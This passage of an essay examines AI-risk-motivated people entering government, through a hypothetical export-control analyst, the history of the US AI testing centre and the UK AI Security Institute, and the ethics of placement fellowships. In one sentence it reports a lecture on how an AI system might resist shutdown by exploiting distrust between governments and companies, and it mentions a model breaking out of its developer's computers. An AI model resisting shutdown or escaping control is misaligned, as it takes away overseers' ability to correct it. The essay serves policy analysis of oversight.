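Absorption reduces Leah's impact by over two-fifths. In the fifth year, promotion raises her influence by a quarter but the gap shrinks by a fifth, so her yearly impact stays the same. In the sixth year it would begin to fall. If the gap shrank by only 10% a year, her total impact would be 0.80 and her yearly impact would keep rising until the ninth year.

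The example can also test the reasoning behind the effectiveness trap. Suppose Leah behaves exactly like the runner-up for three years and then presses as hard as she originally meant to. She changes 0.63 decisions in years four and five, compared with 1.05 if she had spoken up throughout. Her silence is worthwhile only if it makes her at least two-thirds more influential in those two years than she would otherwise have been. If her willingness to press also shrinks by 20% a year while she waits, she changes only 0.29 decisions in those two years, and her silence would have to more than double her influence to be worthwhile.

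Thomson ended his article with a story about Henry Stimson, a former secretary of state and of war. Asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson reportedly said that you bring to Washington a few able men who believe peace is possible, work them until they no longer believe it, then throw them out and bring in new ones. With the invented numbers, though, frequent replacement does worse than a long stay. A series of officials who each served two years would change about 0.09 decisions a year, against 0.12 for one who stayed five years and became partly absorbed, because newcomers have so little influence. Each departing official's successor would also have to share her concern, which is unlikely where such people are rare.

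### When a change of mind is learning

Leah might press less often because she has learned she was wrong. She may arrive convinced that a limit on rented chips would slow the most dangerous projects, then read enough contracts to see that companies could easily get around it. A colleague who persuaded her to drop the idea would have helped her achieve her aim.

The formula treats this as a loss unless it accounts for mistakes. In the earlier invented example, she changed 0.14 decisions a year, but being wrong 30% of the time reduced the net benefit to 0.056. If experience teaches her to drop half of her mistaken proposals and none of the sound ones, she changes only 0.119 decisions a year, but the net benefit rises to 0.077. Someone who measured only how often she spoke up would think the institution was absorbing her.

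Learning from a job and absorbing the institution's views can feel the same, since a person who has changed her mind usually thinks she has good reasons. One check is whether she can explain those reasons to someone who shares her original concern and gains nothing from the department's policy. Secrecy limits this check, because some of the best evidence may be in intelligence reports or company documents she can't show anyone. She can still ask herself whether the evidence would have changed her mind before she took the job.

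Leah can also check what else changes when her views do. Hooghe suggests that if people's preferences change whenever their incentives do, self-interest probably explains those preferences. American chip policy makes this unusually easy to test. If Leah were convinced by the case for strict controls under one president and by the case for looser ones under the next, with no new evidence in between, she would have reason to distrust herself. Absorption should also push her views mostly in directions that make her job easier. If she is learning instead, she should sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions, such as that a rule her office strongly supports has no effect.

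Former officials can also help. Murdoch and colleagues note that a person can adopt a new belief without giving up her older values, and that the belief can depend on her staying in the group. If people who held Leah's job still defend its assumptions years after leaving, their belief doesn't depend on staying. Her present colleagues' views haven't been tested in this way because they haven't left.

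### Which safeguards might work?

Advice to people in Leah's position often includes writing down their aims, keeping friends outside government, saving money, setting a date to review the decision, and deciding in advance what they would refuse to do. Nobody seems to have tested these precautions on officials, but the mechanisms above suggest where each might fail.

Writing down one's aims helps mainly against a gradual change in values, because people revise their memories of what they used to think. "Reduce existential risk from AI" is too vague, since almost any task in the office could count. Leah could more usefully write that she expects the office to consider catastrophic misuse in its rules on cloud computing, and list the evidence that would convince her she was wrong. She could then compare her later reasons with what she wrote. She should assume that colleagues may one day read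 it. Whether she ought to tell them her aims from the start is a separate question.

Friends outside the department can tell Leah if she has started to sound like it. They also make it easier to hold a minority view, much as a single ally did for the students in Asch's experiments. But two of Kjeldsen's social workers, who had no colleagues from their own profession in their new jobs at small private organisations, relied on outside contacts for professional advice, and Kjeldsen thinks this made help harder to reach when they ran into trouble. Leah's friends also can't read a confidential licence application. If they all share her fears, they may mistake ordinary learning for betrayal, so at least one of them should be someone who thinks she worries too much.

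Savings would let her resign without another job lined up. They would have helped the budget examiner in Miles's story, who changed sides for a better salary. But Thomson's officials were rich and still stayed silent because they were afraid of losing access, which may be a stronger reason for silence than money.

Setting a review date in advance deals with Hirschman's problem that there is always a reason to stay a little longer. But Leah shouldn't judge herself by results, because they are too rare. Using the invented totals above, and treating changed decisions as independent rare events, she has about a 35% chance of changing no decisions in five years even if her commitment never weakens, and about a 55% chance if she is gradually absorbed. She could therefore infer very little from a blank record about whether she had been absorbed.

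Her own behaviour is easier to count. In the example, she presses for the safer option in four of the five decisions in her first year and in about two of the five in her fifth. She could record each time she meant to raise something, whether she did, and if not, why. If she writes "no time" ten times, she should seek a different assignment, while ten entries of "wrong moment" would suggest the effectiveness trap. To catch domestication, she would also need to record whether anyone answered her point or changed a draft because of it. An outside friend should set the date and ask to hear the tally, leaving out anything confidential, because she could easily postpone the review if she were tired and doing it alone.

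Leah can set limits in advance for moments when she would otherwise bargain with herself. She might decide never to sign a technical assessment she believes is false, or never to help conceal a dangerous test result from the officials responsible for acting on it. Thomson observed that people develop a stake in decisions they have taken part in, so changing course later means disowning a series of earlier choices. Leah has no such stake before she starts the job, so that is the best time to set her limits. They should cover her own actions, because a junior analyst who promised to resign over every bad policy would soon have to leave.

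Limits work best against a single outrageous request and poorly against a series of small steps. If a reviewer softens "could escape human control" to "could behave unexpectedly" one year, and cuts the sentence for length the next, nobody has asked Leah to lie. To notice the change, she would have to compare the latest memo with one she wrote when she arrived.

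## What happened to AI safety specialists who joined government?

Political leaders can redirect a whole agency by order, without waiting for absorption. They have redirected the US testing centre several times since 2024, and one of the best-known researchers on catastrophic AI risk worked there for most of that period. Leah has wondered whether to apply to the centre instead of taking the export-control job.

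### The first recruits

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the five people the department added to the institute's leadership in April 2024. One of them, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The other four were two federal officials, the director of a university's AI division and a political scientist, so Christiano's background was unusual even among the institute's leaders.

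Axios reported that his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models that raised national security concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that the appointment showed Commerce was taking a "sensible, neutral, and balanced" approach to AI risks.

In March 2024, before Christiano joined NIST, the technology site VentureBeat cited anonymous sources who said that some staff were threatening to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. It is hard to find a named official who resigned over it, so the sources may have exaggerated, or the anger may have passed. But if the report is right, staff were judging Christiano by his movement before he had run any tests, much as Kanter's saleswomen found that colleagues saw the stereotype first.

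The institute was also short of money from the start, even under President Biden, who supported its work. When Christiano arrived, NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of Biden's executive order on AI. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2024 and in each of the next two years.

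### A new president and a new name

In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, Axios and Bloomberg reported that his administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, choosing those still on probation. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this included most of the AI Safety Institute's staff, because the institute was so new. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving, and NIST had no permanent director either.

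Campaigners for AI safety feared that the planned cuts would end the institute, but it survived. The cuts don't seem to have been aimed at people who worried about AI, since they also threatened the NIST team paying out subsidies for chip factories. Firing everyone on probation removes a few junior staff from an old office, but it can remove almost everyone from a new one, including the experts the office was created to employ.

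In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre was now supposed to help American companies innovate as well as check that their models were secure. It also began to publish evaluations of Chinese models, starting in September 2025 with a report on the shortcomings and risks of DeepSeek's models.

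The daily work changed less than Lutnick's speech suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the core task as much the same under both presidents, namely testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. That description leaves out loss of control, the danger Christiano is best known for studying. But testing how well a model can hack also gives some idea of whether it could break out of its developer's computers, so a specialist could pursue his original concern through work the new leadership wanted for other reasons.

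### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Both Tom's Hardware and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* say he lost the job after four days.

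Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. Transformer writes that the White House stepped in to remove him. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign days after he began leading the centre. Mitchell, writing for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, says Burns was still in the onboarding process when the Commerce Department selected someone else. According to a note on her article, an earlier version said Burns would leave the centre. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction, which leaves open whether he had started.

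The accounts may disagree less about his status than they appear to, because a new director could easily be in office and still be filling in forms during his first week. Who made the decision matters more. If it was the White House, the department that recruited Burns could not protect its choice for even a week. Someone so new had little protection against dismissal anyway.

Most accounts attribute Burns's removal to the feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, and some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they thought the feud explained his removal. None of these reports cites his views on AI risk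 as a reason, so an engineer with the same career who dismissed the risk of extinction might have lost the job too.

That is only a little reassuring for people who want to enter government to reduce existential risk. Most people who can test the most advanced models learned how at a few companies, and any of those companies could get into a dispute with a president. Leah has never worked for one of them, so on this point she is safer than a better-qualified candidate.

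Burns's case is also unusual because we know who got the job instead. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall didn't stay long enough for us to compare his work with what Burns might have done. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, reported on 20 July that Fall had left after about three months, but gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

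### The order to stop publishing

The centre at first seemed to be growing under Fall. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies had renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities. Later that month the announcement disappeared from the department's website. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered it removed while they finished an executive order on AI.

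Trump signed that order on 2 June, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. A national security memo from the same period discussed threats from AI but did not mention the centre.

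Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps people break into computers could be useful to criminals. The NSA also knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does. But the order to stop covered the centre's model assessments in general. Some officials thought the administration was setting up a new group to do work the centre already did, and others saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing.

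Republicans objected as well. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, and praised its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The halt was still in place in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

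The first big test of the centre's influence came in the same month as the halt. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw it. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* traces the decision to a series of disputes. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos, and then learned that about 50 more already had it. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. When Amazon reported a security weakness in the new model, they treated it as the latest in a series of lapses. (A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account and said that the company had shared the name of the partner in question.)

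The centre seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. According to the officials, the technical finding that mattered came from Amazon. The legal power to act came from export controls, the field Leah would work in, but a new analyst would have had no say in how the department used that power. Even Lutnick was largely left out of the debate about Mythos until the administration needed his department to issue the controls.

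The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but the centre couldn't publish its assessment, so the public had to rely on the company's summary of their findings.

The administration lowered the chance that pressing for a decision would change the result (r in the formula for changed decisions) for all the specialists at once. It did not alter what they wanted or how often they pressed for it. An unpublished warning can still persuade the developer and other officials, but legislators, outside researchers and most foreign governments will not see it.

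### Towards the White House

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People who worry about extinction from AI usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the name is no evidence that his administration now shares their concern.

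According to a Reuters summary that CNA carried on 12 October, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where AI decisions were made. The three officials' names have not become public.

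The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story also carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could be an early form of the planned move or a substitute for it. Critics said the administration might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money.

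One of the three officials might now be able to tell the president's advisers directly that a model is dangerous, instead of sending her warning through several reviewers at Commerce. But her new superiors would also know about every finding that embarrasses them, and could decide who else hears of it.

### What carried on

The centre kept testing models throughout. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the public had never seen. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying system could do. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that internal testing was continuing, and two sources familiar with the centre told Transformer the same in July.

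Some of the centre's work expanded. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in 2024, but five developers had done so by May 2026, including Elon Musk's xAI, which had stayed out of the institute's early work on standards. The centre also began a project on standards for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes how in March it started working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data.

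Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, more than two years after he was hired. He had outlasted one president, one permanent director and Burns, and had nearly outlasted Fall. His role had changed by September, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and described him as a senior technical adviser at the centre. It said he would take no part in government matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

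It is unclear whether he still has a government post. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) used the past tense, saying he "served" as an adviser. Financial News (2026) reported he had left the centre but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. By November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, was introducing him as a former official. If he is still an adviser, the recusal keeps him from the testing he joined to do.

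Christiano shows little sign of absorption. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he wrote that he did not intend these as precise estimates. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. That month he also gave public lectures in Toronto, where he described how an AI system might resist being shut down by exploiting distrust between governments, companies and the public (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

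But Christiano had two advantages that Leah lacks. He had worked on the subject for years before he entered government, and he could leave for a prominent position elsewhere. We also can't tell from his later openness how often he raised loss of control in meetings as an official.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in late 2023, also changed direction. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on social problems such as bias and disinformation. For someone worried about extinction this was arguably a gain, since the institute continued to work on severe risks. But specialists who had joined to study bias could fairly say that their agency had been redirected.

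| | US testing centre | UK AISI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $15 million, including a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | July to November 2026 |
| Staff, relative to the US centre | 1 | More than 3 | July 2026 |
| Access to political leaders | On the edge of the main decisions | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister | July 2026 |
| Publication | No public model assessments since June | New technical guidance for testing | October to November 2026 |
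| Legal power over developers | None | None of its own | July 2026 |

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, while the Associated Press gives a ratio of about eight. The ratios differ because Transformer counts $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, while the Associated Press counts only the money from Congress. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

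Access is harder to measure. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. UK AISI also works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings feed into their rules. The jobs are a matter of record, but the judgement that Britain does this better comes from Transformer, a sympathetic outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker that supports much of the work on AI risk.

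UK AISI was still publishing after its American counterpart stopped. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported on new guidance from the institute in October about problems that arise when developers train and test advanced models.

### Specialists, money, law or politics?

Good specialists were not enough to make the American centre succeed, even though Transformer calls its technical staff some of the strongest in Washington. Christiano held the same job under the president who founded the centre and the one who stopped its reports, so his ability can't explain why it published in May but not in July. He and his colleagues may still have been necessary, because without good testers there would have been no reports for Senator Budd to defend, and companies would have had less reason to hand over unreleased models.

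Having more specialists probably helps a government unit find problems. The documents that OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. UK AISI has three times the staff, so it ought to find more. Suppose, as an illustration, that it finds three of every four weaknesses and the documents list six in total. UK AISI would then have found all six about 18% of the time (0.75 to the sixth power), even if the American centre were equally good for its size. The centre may also have reported weaknesses privately or found them in classified work. The gap therefore suggests that money and staff help, but doesn't show how much.

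Shortages of money and staff are the easiest problems to fix, at least in principle. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre needed more resources, partly because people who can do this testing earn far more in private companies. He hoped to recruit them for short "tours of duty". A bill that the committee had approved unanimously would double the centre's funding to $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. But even with a larger staff, the centre could not have published anything in June.

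Neither institute can make a developer do anything, so legal authority can't explain why the two fared differently. Its absence could explain why both are easy to ignore. American car regulators crash-test vehicles, publish the results and set binding standards, so a manufacturer can't treat a bad result as advice. Neither AI institute has ever had such powers, so comparing the two gives no evidence of what those powers would achieve.

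Obernolte's bill would write the centre's duties into statute, which would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill would not by itself stop a White House from replacing the director, or ensure that anyone listened to the centre. In June the administration had all the legal power it needed to act against Anthropic, and it used that power with little involvement from the testers.

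Political support is the explanation that best fits the record. In the US, the testers lost the right to publish within days of an executive order, although their staff, budget and lack of legal powers did not change. In Britain, a senior specialist advises the prime minister and the institute continues to publish. But the two countries differ in many other ways. Most of the leading developers are American, so a harsh report by the US government could hurt companies that its president wants to promote, while a British report would mostly concern foreign firms. Britain also had no equivalent of the US government's feud with Anthropic. Two institutes are too few to separate the effect of political support from the effects of these other differences.

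A safety institute can be close to political leaders without having their support. Leung's second job, working for the prime minister, seems to strengthen the British institute, yet critics see similar closeness to the White House as a threat to the American one. The difference may be that UK AISI can still publish its work. A minister takes a political risk by ignoring a published warning, but can ignore a secret one without consequences for himself until something goes wrong.

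Specialists can also earn some support through their work. By the summer of 2026 the centre's defenders included a Republican senator, the Republican sponsor of its bill and OpenAI, whose models it tests. Budd praised its reports on DeepSeek because they helped American companies compete with China. Testing a Chinese model for security flaws may not have been the most urgent task for someone like Christiano, but such work gave people with different motives a reason to keep the centre open.

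### The people who left no record

Most public information about the centre concerns a few senior people. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives neither numbers nor reasons. None of these reports would include a junior tester who left after the threatened layoffs of February 2025, or someone who saw what happened to Burns and never applied. Christiano stayed for two years and then joined the board that oversees the world's best-known AI company, but he did unusually well, so his case is a poor guide to how the route turns out for most people.

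The record is also biased toward failures, because a removal after four days makes news and a flaw that a developer fixes before release usually doesn't. Several of the 40 evaluations may have prevented harm, and some people who know may not be allowed to say so. Much of the reporting also relies on anonymous officials, who had their own reasons to talk during a fight over who should control testing.

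It is also unclear how many of the centre's staff took their jobs because of existential risk. Christiano's concern is public, but the order to stop publishing would have hurt an evaluator who joined to protect the country from hackers just as much. The history is therefore better evidence about technical specialists in a small, new agency than about officials motivated by existential risk. Leah's export office is older and has legal powers of its own, so a president is more likely to change its policy than to leave it with nothing to do.

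The history adds one reason for such people to spread out across offices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten specialists enter government and that political leaders have a 30% chance of sidelining any one unit during a presidential term. If all ten join the same unit, there is a 30% chance that none has any influence. If two join each of five units, and each unit's risk is independent, that chance falls to about 1 in 400. On average three of the ten are sidelined either way, but having somebody who still has access may matter a great deal in an emergency.

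Units under one president are not independent, and testers can't spread out across the government as easily as analysts can because they need colleagues and shared equipment. Institutes in different countries are more independent. UK AISI tests many of the same American models as the centre, so when the White House stopped the centre's reports in June 2026, outsiders could still learn something about those models from the British institute.

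## Is it legitimate to take a public post to advance a cause?

People who fear extinction may find it sensible to spread themselves across several government offices, but the plan can look like infiltration to people who don't share that fear. The public would pay Leah's salary, and voters haven't asked for an export-control analyst whose main aim is to prevent human extinction.

### What officials promise

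Under Britain's Civil Service Code, integrity means putting the obligations of public service above one's own interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice on rigorous analysis of the evidence, so an official may not ignore inconvenient facts. Impartiality means acting on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials may not frustrate it by declining to take the actions it requires. An official who has tried the procedures for raising concerns and still can't carry out an instruction must resign.

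New federal employees in the United States swear to support and defend the Constitution and to "well and faithfully discharge" the duties of their office. They also swear to do so "without any mental reservation or purpose of evasion". Leah would owe her loyalty to the Constitution and not to the president personally, but faithful work normally includes following lawful instructions. Federal ethics rules also require employees to act impartially and forbid them from using their office for private gain. If Leah were active in an AI safety charity that became a party to a case she was handling, she might have to step aside or ask an ethics official for permission to continue.

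Neither country requires officials to have a particular motive. Someone can join an environment agency because they love rivers, or the Commerce Department because they worry about the Chinese army. The oath would be a problem for a recruit who privately intended to follow instructions only when doing so lowered the risk of extinction, because that intention is a mental reservation.

*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that the Hindustan Times republished in October 2026, says it is too crude to call effective altruists undemocratic fanatics. But it warns that their reasoning gives little weight to rules such as keeping promises. An oath of office is a promise, so before Leah takes it, she should know whether she would keep it when breaking it seemed to do more good.

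### The democratic objection

A British civil servant who works on law and AI and is drawn to effective altruism described the conflict on the Effective Altruism Forum after four years in government. Ministers have a democratic mandate, while civil servants are hired on merit, so their authority comes through ministers, who can overrule them even when the evidence supports the officials. The writer finds this frustrating because ministers worry about elections and headlines and seldom plan more than five years ahead. The writer also had some sympathy for the motive of a colleague who had tried to block cuts to benefits for vulnerable people, but thinks officials who try to block a policy are failing in their duties.

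The writer also worries that a government has to serve every need. A charity can work on the largest risk and ignore everything else, but a government also has to negotiate trade, control immigration and make sure local councils can collect the bins. If it neglects this work, there may be nobody else to do it.

Another civil servant with similar experience replied that neither conflict had caused much trouble in practice. On this account, the official gives ministers the most careful advice possible and lets them decide, even if they decide badly. Ministers rarely settle every detail, so the official settles the rest in whatever way does the most good. The official can also specialise in a field like AI because colleagues look after other needs.

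The point about specialising is persuasive for a junior post. Leah's work on chips wouldn't stop anyone from collecting bins. Her position would be harder to justify if she rose to run a team that handled both AI chips and sanctions on Russia, and moved staff off the sanctions because they had little to do with extinction. She would then be choosing between national priorities, which is the secretary of commerce's job.

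Filling in the details a policy leaves open is riskier than the reply suggests, because those details can decide what the policy does. Suppose the secretary chooses a light reporting rule for data centres to avoid burdening American cloud companies. Leah could follow the wording of that decision but defeat its purpose by defining "large customer" so broadly that the rule covers nearly everyone.

Officials decide many things that no politician ever considers, so their ethics can't consist only of obedience. In *The Machinery of Government* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that they should use this freedom according to principles on which a liberal state already rests, mainly efficiency, equality and liberty. They should not use it to promote their own ideals about how people ought to live.

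Leah can meet much of this standard, because nearly everyone wants to go on living. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule lowers the chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in a million. With 340 million people, that saves 340 lives on average. If the government values each life at $10 million, the rule is worth $3.4 billion, even without counting people who haven't been born. This result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure, so her superiors need to see it and be free to reject it. If she also counted trillions of possible future people, almost any sacrifice today would seem justified. Many voters would reject that conclusion, and she has no authority to adopt it on their behalf.

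The fear is no longer confined to a small movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But poll results aren't instructions to an analyst, and Americans also elected a president who, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), has called the danger a hoax.

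Americans also disagree about what officials owe an elected president. The administration defends Schedule Policy/Career as a way to make policy staff answer to the president. *The campaign against federal workers turns ominous* (2026), a Federal News Network opinion article, replies that since 1883 both parties had accepted that career staff should tell the truth to whoever is in charge. Leah would owe her superiors honest advice on either view. If analysts hide evidence from a president, he can't direct policy properly and voters can't fairly judge him for the result.

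### From choosing a post to obstructing a policy

The political scientist Rosemary O'Leary has studied officials who work against their superiors' wishes, a practice she calls "guerrilla government". In *The Ethics of Dissent*, first published in 2006, she describes Claude Ferguson, a Forest Service supervisor in Indiana who opposed letting off-road vehicles into his forest and secretly helped environmentalists fight his own agency. Other officials in her research leaked information, wrote letters for sympathetic groups to sign, or failed to carry out orders they thought were wrong. O'Leary doesn't treat all of them as villains, and some were probably right about the environment. But because these officials acted in secret, their superiors couldn't weigh their arguments.

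Wanting a public post to advance a cause is not a step towards wrongdoing, though critics of risk-motivated officials sometimes talk as if it were. If Leah applies to the export-control office because she thinks its work matters, she competes with the other applicants and the department decides whether to hire her. She wrongs nobody unless she lies in her application.

Arguing openly is also part of the job. If a model trained on rented chips could help someone make a pathogen, an analyst who knows this and leaves it out gives worse advice. The British civil servant who raised the democratic objection also says that some of the most effective officials are clear about their values and push for their ideas, and that ministers seem to want this. Leah should stop arguing, or at least argue differently, once the decision is made and she has to carry it out.

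Choosing what superiors see is harder to judge, because every memo leaves out most of what its author knows. Leah might omit a technical annex because the secretary has only ten minutes to read. She might also omit a report finding that companies could easily evade the rule she favours. The British Code forbids the second omission, and an honest American analyst would avoid it too. Leah can ask herself whether she would have included the report if it had supported her view, and whether her director would feel misled if he later saw what she had left out.

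Someone who fears extinction has an unusually strong temptation to hide evidence. Suppose Leah thinks that hiding the report would lower the risk of human extinction by one in ten million (an invented figure). With eight billion people alive, that comes to 800 lives on average, and almost no ordinary rule about honesty seems to outweigh 800 lives. But the analyst who worries about China could make the same calculation about losing a war and hide whatever supports Leah's side. The director would then have two misleading memos and no way to correct either. Leah's estimate might also be wrong, and hiding the report keeps it from the people most likely to notice her mistake.

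Obstruction would mean, for example, delaying a lawful licence application until the buyer gave up. Leah has better options if she believes a decision is dangerous. American law protects most federal employees who disclose, through permitted channels, what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She could also ask for another assignment, or resign and criticise the policy in public. None of these is sure to work, but each leaves the decision with someone who can be held accountable for it.

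### The Horizon fellowship

These distinctions apply to individual officials. When an organisation places many people, there is also the question of whether its donors are buying influence. Most of the argument has been about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two.

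Horizon began as a project of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the grant-maker's money. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made and then talk to possible host offices. Horizon pays them if both sides agree to a match. Most earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, while recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said Horizon kept pay well below what companies offer because it wanted people who would later stay on at a government salary.

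Many do seem to stay. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a charity that recommends organisations to donors, reported that all of Horizon's more than 50 fellows had found a placement and that all who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers. By late 2025, in a job advert on Mediabistro, Horizon claimed more than 100 placements. In a fellowship advert that year, it said that over 90% of former fellows had moved into full-time policy and government jobs. The fellows had applied to a programme designed to start such careers, so many would have tried to enter policy anyway.

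### Politico's charge

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

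Critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using this network to draw attention to extinction and away from the harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy among the neglected problems. She also feared that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

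Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing them. Its spokesman argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI most, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said the fellow in his office had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act.

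The denial about screening needs a qualification. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks and technology’s long-term impacts", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview. Horizon's later page left out the invitation. Still, an invitation like this could change who applies, as the Zambian health ministry's posters did without anyone screening for ambition.

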